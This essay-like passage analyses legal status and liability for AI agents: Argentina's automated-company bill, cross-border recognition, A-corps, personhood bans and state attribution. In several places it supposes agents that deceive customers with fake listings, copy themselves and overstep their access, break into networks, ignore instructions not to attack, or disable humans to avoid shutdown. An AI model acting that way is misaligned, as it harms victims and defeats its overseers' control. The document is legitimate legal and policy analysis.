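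The bill is not law. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended it in the Senate on 24 June. It then stalled until the governing bloc revived it in committee on 11 August, as Ybarra reported in *Senado* (2026). La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) says specialists gave the committee differing views. The committee debate is the last reported step, and neither chamber is known to have voted.

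A competing bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, but includes "human responsibility" in its title. The senate of Corrientes province has passed a resolution defending provincial powers that the government's bill might affect. Even if Congress passed the government's bill, nobody could form an automated company under it until 180 days after its publication.

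### Milei's case

Milei set out the case for the bill in the Financial Times on 4 June, in an article that Sturzenegger contributed to. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) summarises the article. Milei wants to attract investment with unregulated AI, low taxes and the new kind of company. He thinks nobody will run AI systems without limited liability, because the systems make their own judgements in unpredictable surroundings. He compares the bill to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which let people invest in voyages without risking everything they owned.

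He also cites *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case in California brought after users of a DAO lost money to a hacker. The court held that the DAO could count as a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts, so somebody holding a few tokens might have to cover other people's losses. This is a good argument for giving DAOs a proper legal form.

That argument is much weaker for automated companies, because a company that runs AI agents already has limited liability. OpenAI's shareholders don't personally owe Hugging Face anything for the July break-in. The comparison with 1602 is also flawed, because merchants who lent money to the Dutch East India Company could ask for higher interest, but the people its ships reached had no such choice. In 1621 its forces killed, enslaved or drove out most of the population of the Banda Islands. Limited liability is easiest to justify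 against creditors who agreed to take the risk, and victims of a rogue agent usually haven't agreed to it.

Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, reports that Sturzenegger told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe. The label in the company's name warns customers and would let regulators compare automated companies with others. But an owner who can't lose more than a small investment has less reason to pay for testing and monitoring. Requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital would answer much of this objection and still allow the experiment to go ahead.

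### The critics' case

The best-known critic is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argued publicly with Milei about the plan in June. He worries more generally that an AI with legal personality could make its own decisions, whereas companies have always been legal fictions with humans deciding for them. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, he imagined an incorporated AI that grows rich and spends its money lobbying politicians.

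Milei's government can reply that the bill keeps human administrators and doesn't let an AI own anything. That answers the literal charge that the bill makes AI a person. It is less convincing on human control, since the general rules on administrators don't limit how many companies one person may serve. Someone paid a small fee to serve as administrator of 300 automated companies could hardly supervise any of them.

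Objections at the June hearing concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, according to Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. The bill partly addresses money laundering by requiring a DAO to link every token to an identified holder or risk losing its registration. But officials would need a court order to inspect parts of the DAO's software that are trade secrets, and public registries could not add their own conditions.

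Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) describes the attribution of intention, liability and proof when no human being operates the business as the most delicate legal problem. The bill addresses liability, at least on paper, but does less about proof. A DAO's records must allow someone to reconstruct its finances later, but Articles 14 and 102 don't require a company to keep a log of what its agents decided or why. El Mostrador's headline phrase, "laboratory of artificial impunity", seems exaggerated for an automated company with a solvent administrator but is closer to the truth for a DAO with no money.

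### A customer in Spain

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how foreign courts would treat these companies, so this example applies the general rules to an invented case. An agent of an Argentine automated company sells a woman in Valencia a camera online for €3,000, but the camera doesn't exist. Nobody at the company told the agent to lie, but it had learned that fake listings increased revenue.

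A Spanish court would probably accept that the company exists. Under Spain's Civil Code, the law of a company's nationality governs its formation, representation and dissolution, and a company formed and based in Argentina is Argentine. Most countries have a similar rule, though some look instead at where the company is actually run. But companies whose main establishment or business is in Spain are supposed to have their registered office there, so one that registered in Buenos Aires and sold only to Spaniards might have trouble. It couldn't rely on the EU's freedom of establishment, which protects companies formed in member states.

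Courts can refuse to apply foreign law that violates their own country's public policy. A Spanish court would have weak grounds for doing so with an automated company, because Spain also allows companies with one owner and no staff, and the automated company has a human responsible for supervision. The grounds would be stronger against a DAO whose members nobody could trace.

Refusing to recognise the company might not help the customer anyway, if it left her with nobody to sue. German courts instead treat some companies from outside the EU as partnerships, whose members are personally liable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took this approach in 2008 with a Swiss company run from Germany. If a court did the same with an Argentine company, the customer could still sue it, and its owners would lose their protection from liability.

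Recognition also doesn't mean that Argentine law decides everything. If the company aimed its business at Spain, EU rules let the customer sue at home and keep the protection of Spanish consumer law, even though the seller is outside the EU. She should be able to win her money back from the company fairly easily.

Holding individuals responsible would be harder. Criminal fraud in Spain requires someone to deceive on purpose, and a company's criminal liability depends on an offence by a person acting for it, so the agent's lie might not be enough for a conviction. In a civil claim, a Spanish court would generally look to Argentine law to decide when owners must pay a company's debts. Under the bill, the company's bylaws could choose foreign law for disputes among the owners, but that choice would not bind the customer, and she could still ask the court to disregard the company's separate personality.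 She would also have a good claim against the administrator if complaints from earlier customers had gone unread.

Her last problem is collecting the money. If the company's only assets were in Argentina, an Argentine court would first have to recognise the Spanish judgment.

### Which state could protect the company

Suppose Spanish authorities unlawfully seize the company's money and refuse to return it. A company's own state can take up its case through diplomatic protection, as it can for a citizen. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice had to decide which state that was for a company that supplied electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court had declared the company bankrupt in 1948, and most of its shareholders were apparently Belgian. The Court rejected Belgium's claim because the company had been formed under Canadian law and had its registered office in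 Canada, so the right to protect it belonged to Canada.

Under that rule, Argentina could protect the automated company even if a Spaniard owned it and the agent ran on a server in Ireland. The registered office raises some doubt, because the bill lets a company have only an electronic one. But the company would still have to name the Argentine judicial district it submits to, and that may be enough of a connection.

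The International Law Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection contain an exception under which a company is protected by a state other than the one where it was formed. It applies if nationals of the other state control the company, it does no substantial business where it was formed, and its management and financial control are both in that other state. A company run by a Spaniard from Madrid would meet this test, but Spain would then have to bring the claim against itself, so in practice there would be no claim. If software did all the managing, it would be hard to say where the management was. The exception might then not apply, leaving Argentina as the protecting state for a company with almost no connection to it.

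Argentina could refuse, and the company would normally have to try the Spanish courts first. This protection also would not shield the company from the customer's lawsuit.

### Would Argentina be responsible for the fraud?

Registering the company would not make the fraud Argentina's act, just as incorporation in Delaware doesn't make a company's conduct an act of the United States. The International Law Commission says in its commentary that even a state's creation of a company is not enough on its own to attribute the company's later conduct to that state. Spain would need evidence of a closer link, such as instructions from Argentine officials.

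Spain might instead claim that Argentina failed in its duty of due diligence, and the limits on what registries may ask would be useful evidence. But the harm from one fake camera is far too small to support such a claim.

### The company without members

American law may already offer a way to go further than Milei's bill. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), the law professor Shawn Bayern described a method that uses a limited liability company (LLC), a type of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves.

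1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person withdraws, and nobody takes their place.

The software controls an LLC, which is a legal person, though the software itself is still not one. The LLC can own property, sign contracts and sue, and no human is entitled to overrule the software.

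The obvious objection is that many states have adopted a model statute that dissolves an LLC after 90 days without a member. Bayern replies that an operating agreement can override this rule, because it is not on the statute's list of rules that an agreement can't change. Matthew Scherer, another American lawyer, has argued that courts would reject this reading because legislators never meant to let an LLC carry on indefinitely without members. Scherer's view seems more likely to prevail. A grace period makes sense as time for a dead owner's heirs to find a replacement, and it would be an odd way to permit ownerless companies.

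In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki warned that, if Bayern is right, criminals would be among the most likely to use the loophole, and states competing for registration fees would have little reason to close it. Other places usually recognise a company that is valid where it was formed, so one permissive state would be enough for such companies to operate elsewhere. The customer in Valencia would be worse off with a memberless LLC than with an Argentine automated company, which must at least have an owner and an administrator she could pursue.

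The Argentine bill might contain a similar loophole, though. Article 145 lets a company's bylaws allow members to leave without giving a reason, provided they give up the value of their share and have no outstanding obligations. The general list of events that dissolve a company doesn't include the loss of its last member. A lawyer could have the sole owner of an automated company resign and argue that the company still exists. A judge could answer that Article 1 defines a company as one or more persons, and that with no owners left to appoint administrators, its governing bodies would soon stop working. The bill dissolves a company if its governing bodies stay paralysed for a year. Senators could close the loophole now by adding the loss of the last member to the list.

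## Proposals to give AI agents legal status, and laws that forbid it

Argentina's bill makes a company the legal person and treats the AI as something the company uses. Other proposals would give agents their own legal status or create a new kind of company designed around them. Four American states have passed laws against AI personhood, though only two of those laws forbid it outright.

"Personhood" has several meanings in this debate. A legislature could let victims sue an agent, let the agent own property and sign contracts, or protect it for its own sake, as many countries protect animals from cruelty. Such protection depends on whether an AI system can be conscious or have interests, and it wouldn't settle who must pay for a foreign hospital's lost records. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) separates legal agency from moral status for a similar reason. Companies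 have legal agency without moral status, and the reverse may be true of animals.

### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run". The most sophisticated robots would become "electronic persons" and would have to make good any damage they caused. The essay *Tool or Colleague?* quotes Parliament's request and argues against the idea.

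A robot can't compensate anyone unless somebody provides the money. Parliament therefore also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a register linking each robot's number to the fund that covered it. Manufacturers, owners or users would have paid in advance, so a victim could have collected even after the robot was scrapped. But insurance can do all this without making the robot a legal person, just as car insurance compensates injured pedestrians without making the car one.

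The numbering also suited physical machines. If a program made 17 copies of itself, the register would need a rule on whether the copies share one number and one insurance policy.

The resolution did not bind the Commission, which never proposed the new status. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018, and a Commission expert group concluded in 2019 that existing persons and bodies could and should answer for the harm. In October 2020, Parliament itself recommended that any new liability law start by clarifying that AI systems have no legal personality.

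### Which agent did it?

A court can't make an agent pay until it knows which agent acted. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine someone whose AI assistant offers to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built by other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

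The three scholars distinguish "thin" identity, which means finding the human behind an action, from "thick" identity, which means finding the agent itself. They define an agent as a group of AI programs that pursue the same goals. They think the law needs both kinds of identity, because owners often can't predict or monitor what their agents do, and a penalty on the wrong agent deters nobody. They illustrate this with twins named Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. If each is happy whenever either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything and sign her savings over to Betty. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

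Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp":

1. A human forms the A-corp and appears as its owner in a public register.
2. The A-corp holds money and other property in its own name, and an AI manager gets a secret digital key to act for it.
3. The manager gives other agents limited permissions. One may inspect network settings, for example, and another may spend up to $100.
4. Banks and sellers check each permission against the register before they deal with an agent.
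5. If something goes wrong, the victim sues the A-corp, which can't argue that one of its agents exceeded its authority.

Nobody has to work out how many agents are inside an A-corp. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, so a manager has good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A manager that chooses badly will lose the A-corp's assets, and the A-corp will fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals.

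The A-corp handles the copying and deletion of agents well. A new copy of an agent has no money until the A-corp gives it some, and the A-corp still owes its debts after every agent inside it has gone.

An A-corp with no assets is a bigger problem. Its owners have limited liability unless a court disregards the company because they underfunded it or used it for fraud. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, points out that courts rarely do this. Arbel and colleagues accept that owners might need to bear more liability if experience shows that victims go unpaid. Brensing would put each AI-run company under a human-controlled holding company that is ultimately liable, which helps only if the holding company has money.

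The A-corp also works much better for business deals than for break-ins. An action without the A-corp's digital certificate doesn't legally count as the A-corp's action. The agent that emailed developers under false names in the British test probably wouldn't have attached one, and Hugging Face couldn't check the credentials of the agents that broke in. Arbel and colleagues recognise that strangers can't choose which agents harm them, so they would eventually require agents to register before doing anything significant in public. They would also punish false credentials and make businesses verify the agents they deal with. But if an unregistered agent broke into a hospital, investigators would still have to trace servers and accounts.

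### Contract and property rights

In an earlier article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein made a more ambitious case for economic rights. They consider future agents that are about as capable as people and whose goals conflict with ours. If humans can shut down or retrain such an agent at any time, its safest move may be to disable the humans first. Humans can foresee this, so their safest move is to act before the agent does. Both sides end up attacking, although both would do better by cooperating.

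Salib and Goldstein think giving AI agents the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs would change those incentives, because an agent that could trade with people for years would lose a great deal by starting a conflict. They argue that a right not to suffer needless harm would have little effect on its own, because it would give the agent nothing to trade.

The same rights would let agents own assets that could be used to pay damages. Hadfield and Koh, whom Brensing quotes, say that suing agents in their own name would require them to have assets "capable of being seized by a court". A new agent has no assets, so its first victim would depend on whatever money its developer had set aside. Kalantry objects that the developer will always have more money than it gives the agent, so the victim would do better to sue the developer.

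That is a strong objection to making the agent liable instead of the developer, but a weaker one if both are liable. Arbel and colleagues note that the law already holds both employees and employers responsible for some wrongs. A legislature that gave agents economic rights could keep developers and users liable for their own faults.

If individual agents held these rights directly, an agent facing a large judgment could transfer its money to a copy and let someone delete the original. The threat of deletion also weakens the incentive to cooperate, since an agent that its developer may delete tomorrow has little to gain from a contract that pays next year. The A-corp partly solves both problems by giving the property to a company that outlasts its agents. But the company's human owner can still take out the profits and wind it up, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge.

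It is also unclear how well agents would respond to the threat of losing money. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), an AI Frontiers commentary in favor of keeping the option open, says much more work is needed to establish when legal incentives would influence an AI system.

### Less personhood for more autonomous agents

In *Legal Personhood and AI* (2024), the American law professor Nadia Banteka treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations that can be larger or smaller. She proposes that the bundle shrink as an AI becomes more autonomous, aware or intentional.

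Her reason is that if greater autonomy brought greater personhood, a company could escape liability by releasing the systems it controlled least. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, which misspells her name, illustrates this with two attacks on a power grid. In one, a chatbot tells a user how to carry out the attack, and in the other, an autonomous model carries it out by itself. On the post's reading, Banteka's scale would make the developer liable for the autonomous model's attack but not for the chatbot's advice.

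An autonomous agent's lack of assets would therefore matter less, since the developer would pay. Copying the agent wouldn't help the developer either, because every copy would still be linked to the developer. Deleting the agent might destroy evidence, but the developer would still owe the debt.

The scale is less convincing for simple systems. If the post's reading of it is correct, a chatbot could shield the company behind it from liability even though the chatbot has no money. Jake Moffatt might then have recovered nothing from Air Canada for its chatbot's mistake. Banteka's concern about autonomous agents doesn't require this result, because a legislature could refuse to let any AI shield a company from liability.

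The post also raises harder cases, in which the developer is bankrupt, dead or unknown, or another AI built the agent. An agent that had escaped its developer's control could do damage for years at the developer's expense. Insurance or a public fund would help with some of these cases, as in the European Parliament's scheme.

### Duties without rights

A legislature could also give agents duties without making them legal persons. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing agents to obey the law, including by refusing unlawful instructions. For example, an agent told to break into a competitor's network should refuse, as an honest employee would. The paper calls these agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights.

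In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) argues that agents are already subjects of law in practice, because their actions either comply with it or break it. He notes that frontier AI laws in California and New York refer to conduct by models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Those laws put obligations on developers, but they use human duties to describe what the model must not do.

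These duties are meant to prevent harm, so they don't give victims a new source of compensation. They would still have to sue the developer or user, and might argue that releasing an agent without the required training was careless. An exact copy should behave as well as the original, but someone with access to the model's weights could train the restraint out of it. The training might also fail, just as a direct instruction not to attack sometimes failed with Mythos 5.

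The designer of an agent that works across borders also has to decide which country's laws it should follow. If the US government gave an American company's agent written approval to disable a fraud ring's server abroad, disabling it would probably still break the hacking law of the country where the server is. An agent that followed both countries' laws would therefore refuse the job.

### State laws against AI personhood

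Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, was mainly worried about animals and natural resources gaining rights, but she also told a committee about a planned brothel in Texas that she said was about to give its robots workers' rights. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". Six days after its first hearing, she returned with a version that specified "nonhuman animals" and protected companies.

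AI Frontiers counts bills of this kind in 12 states since 2022 and says that four have become law. The four laws differ more than that count suggests:

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, but preserves the status of companies and other bodies that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022 |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" for reading the state's statutes, after legislators removed an explicit ban |
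| Utah | 2024 | Forbids courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature to grant legal personhood to AI or recognise it |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state's code |

Liebman doesn't count North Dakota's law as a ban, because it is only a rule for interpreting statutes. Tennessee's law looks similar as described by FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. But its sponsors had larger worries, and Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that have appointed robots as chief executives. The law's new definition of "person" should stop an AI from taking any post that a Tennessee statute reserves for a "person".

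Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin declare that AI systems are not sentient. They would also stop an AI from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm.

Kalantry found that the Idaho and Utah sponsors equated legal personhood with being genetically human. This is inconsistent with both states' treatment of companies as persons, as an Idaho senator pointed out at the time. Ehrett (2026) offers a better reason to legislate early, warning in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that lawyers could argue for AI personhood by analogy with the rights of companies. A legislature that opposes AI personhood may want to act before a judge accepts that analogy.

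None of the four enacted laws appears to stop an AI from running a company, because the company, not the AI, would be the legal person. On that reasoning, an A-corp would probably be lawful in Utah, though opponents could argue that it effectively gives an AI personhood. Its legality in Idaho is less certain, because the exception there covers only bodies that state law recognised before July 2022, and the A-corp would be new.

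Utah's wording could also matter in a dispute with a foreign agent. The text published by the Utah Legislature (2024) defines legal personhood to include the "rights and obligations" of both individuals and companies. Suppose another country makes agents legal persons, and one of them defrauds a woman in Salt Lake City. A Utah court couldn't recognise the agent as a defendant, so she couldn't get a judgment against its bank account in the usual way. But the firm that deployed the agent couldn't blame it as a separate legal person either. The ban would help her if the firm had money, but hurt her if the agent held all the assets. Idaho's law forbids only "granting" personhood, which might let its courts recognise a status granted abroad.

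The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged Utah's law in January 2025. A judge dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

### Treating AI as a product

The enacted bans don't specify who is liable for harm an AI causes. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, offers states a model bill that would assign liability. The bill would bar courts from treating an AI model as a legal person and make the most powerful models "products" under each state's existing liability law.

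The developer would count as the manufacturer and could not defend itself by saying the model had acted on its own. Contracts that pushed its liability onto smaller businesses would be void. Developers, distributors and deployers could each have to pay a victim in full, and would then share the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. Courts would consider human control, security and testing before release when deciding whether a model was defective.

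A victim would usually have a solvent defendant under this bill, because only a large company can train a model with 10²⁶ computing operations, the bill's threshold. Copying or deleting an agent would make little difference to the victim's claim. A local distributor or deployer could also be liable, which would give the victim some recourse when the developer is in another country. If someone strips the safeguards from a downloadable model, the developer still counts as the manufacturer unless the change was both substantial and unforeseeable. The developer would struggle to show that the change was unforeseeable, because people often remove safeguards from such models.

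The bill probably would not have helped Hugging Face. The main model in that attack was for OpenAI's internal research, and American product liability usually applies to things that a company has sold or distributed. It also mostly covers injuries and property damage, so it might not cover the cost of investigating an intrusion. A negligence claim would still be the better option. Smaller models fall below the threshold, although an agent built on one can also lock a hospital's files.

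### Are the bans premature?

A commentary in AI Frontiers accepts that today's language models probably shouldn't be legal persons, but objects that legislatures are ruling out every kind of legal status before anyone knows which kinds would be useful. A narrow status that made an agent liable would have very different effects from a right to vote. The commentary recommends specific prohibitions, such as on AI voting or human-AI marriage, and small trials of limited legal status.

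The distinction is a good one, but the newer bills blur it by putting marriage and liability on the same list. The warning about being locked in is less persuasive, because the Idaho and Utah bans are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal or amend to exempt A-corps. The bans mainly stop judges from creating AI persons case by case. Leaving the liability designs to legislatures seems reasonable, since a judge can't set up a public register or require insurance. Liebman, who is mostly concerned with animals and nature, instead urges courts not to leave personhood to legislatures.

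The bans also do little harm to victims at the moment. Victims can already sue the firms that build and deploy agents, and no agent has money of its own to pay damages.

### Could a state disown its own agent?

Governments might also find AI personhood useful for avoiding responsibility. The International Law Commission's commentary presumes that a state-owned company's conduct is its own unless Article 5 or Article 8 attributes it to the state. For example, a government isn't normally responsible if its state-owned airline cheats a foreign supplier.

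Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how this presumption would apply to AI persons, so the following applies the ILC Articles to an invented case. A ministry in State A runs an agent that breaks into a hospital's network in State B. If the agent is a tool, the intrusion is the ministry's own conduct under Article 4. Now suppose the code, servers and officials are the same, but State A's parliament has made registered agents legal persons and the ministry registered this one before using it.

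State A could now compare the agent to the airline, arguing that the ministry had in effect hired a contractor and that State B must prove that officials ordered or controlled this particular intrusion. If the agent had departed from its task, State A could add that the agent had clearly gone beyond its mission, a defence that isn't available for a ministry's own conduct.

State B's best reply is that the agent is in fact part of the state, whatever State A's law calls it. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the International Court of Justice equated people or groups with state organs if they act in "complete dependence" on the state and are "ultimately merely the instrument" of it. The contras and the Bosnian Serb forces didn't meet that test, because they had some real independence. State B should win this argument, because an agent that runs on the ministry's machines, pursues a goal the ministry chose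 and stops when an official switches it off has much less independence than they did.

The commentary also makes an exception for companies that are "a mere device or a vehicle for fraud or evasion". This exception would help if State A had registered the agent to avoid blame, but it would be harder to use if State A had sincerely adopted the same law for every agent in the country.

The outcome is less certain if the agent really is independent. Suppose State A gives it a large budget and a general goal of protecting the country's networks, then lets it rent its own servers and choose its own methods. The agent would then no longer depend completely on the ministry, so State B may have to rely on Article 5 or Article 8. An A-corp is useful to victims in a national court because it has its own assets and stable goals, but these features would also help a government deny responsibility for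 it.

Personhood could also work against State A. One obstacle to treating an AI agent as a disobedient official under Article 7 is that software is not a legal person. If the agent were a legal person under State A's law and the ministry used it for official work, State B could argue that Article 7 covered it directly, making State A responsible even when the agent ignored its orders. Gupta, who reads the Articles as excluding machines, would presumably disagree.

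A legislature could prevent most of this dispute with one sentence in the statute saying that a public body answers for any agent it runs as it would for its own officials. It could also bar public bodies from registering agents. Arbel and colleagues require A-corps to have identifiable human owners. Read literally, that would exclude ministries, but they don't discuss government use. If the statute contains neither rule, a tribunal should look at who launched the agent and for what purpose, and give little weight to its registration. This follows from Gaeta's argument that attribution depends on whether people were performing a function of the state.

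Separate personality could also protect the government's money. In a 1983 case about a Cuban state bank, the US Supreme Court presumed that a government and its separate companies aren't liable for each other's debts. The Court made an exception in that case because Cuba had seized Citibank's branches and dissolved the state bank, and would itself have benefited from the bank's claim against Citibank. A hospital that won a judgment against State A's agent in an American court would face the same presumption. It could collect only what the agent owned, unless it could show that State A extensively controlled the agent or that the presumption would cause a similar injustice.

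### Could an agent have duties under international law?

A national parliament can't give an agent duties under international law, but states could do so together. When the International Court of Justice recognised the United Nations as an international person in 1949, it said that the subjects of a legal system need not all have the same rights, and that their nature depends on the needs of the community. States could therefore agree on a treaty that banned agents from attacking hospitals and created a court to enforce the ban.

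Existing law offers little basis for these proposals. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, and it normally requires intent and knowledge. Companies are mostly outside international criminal law as well. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon held in 2014 that it could try a television company for contempt, but such cases are very rare. In talks on autonomous weapons, states have been moving towards saying that responsibility can't pass to machines.

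AI agents might acquire rights under international law before they acquire any duties. Many investment treaties let companies from one member country bring claims against the government of another, and define a company as any legal entity formed under its home country's law. If a member country made AI agents legal entities, an agent with money abroad could argue that it was a protected investor. Governments that legislate to make AI agents legal persons should check how their treaties define a company.

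Even if an agent had duties of its own, the state that used it would still be responsible. Article 58 of the ILC Articles leaves individual responsibility as a separate question. According to the commentary, a state doesn't clear itself by punishing the officials who carried out a wrongful act, so deleting the agent wouldn't clear it either.
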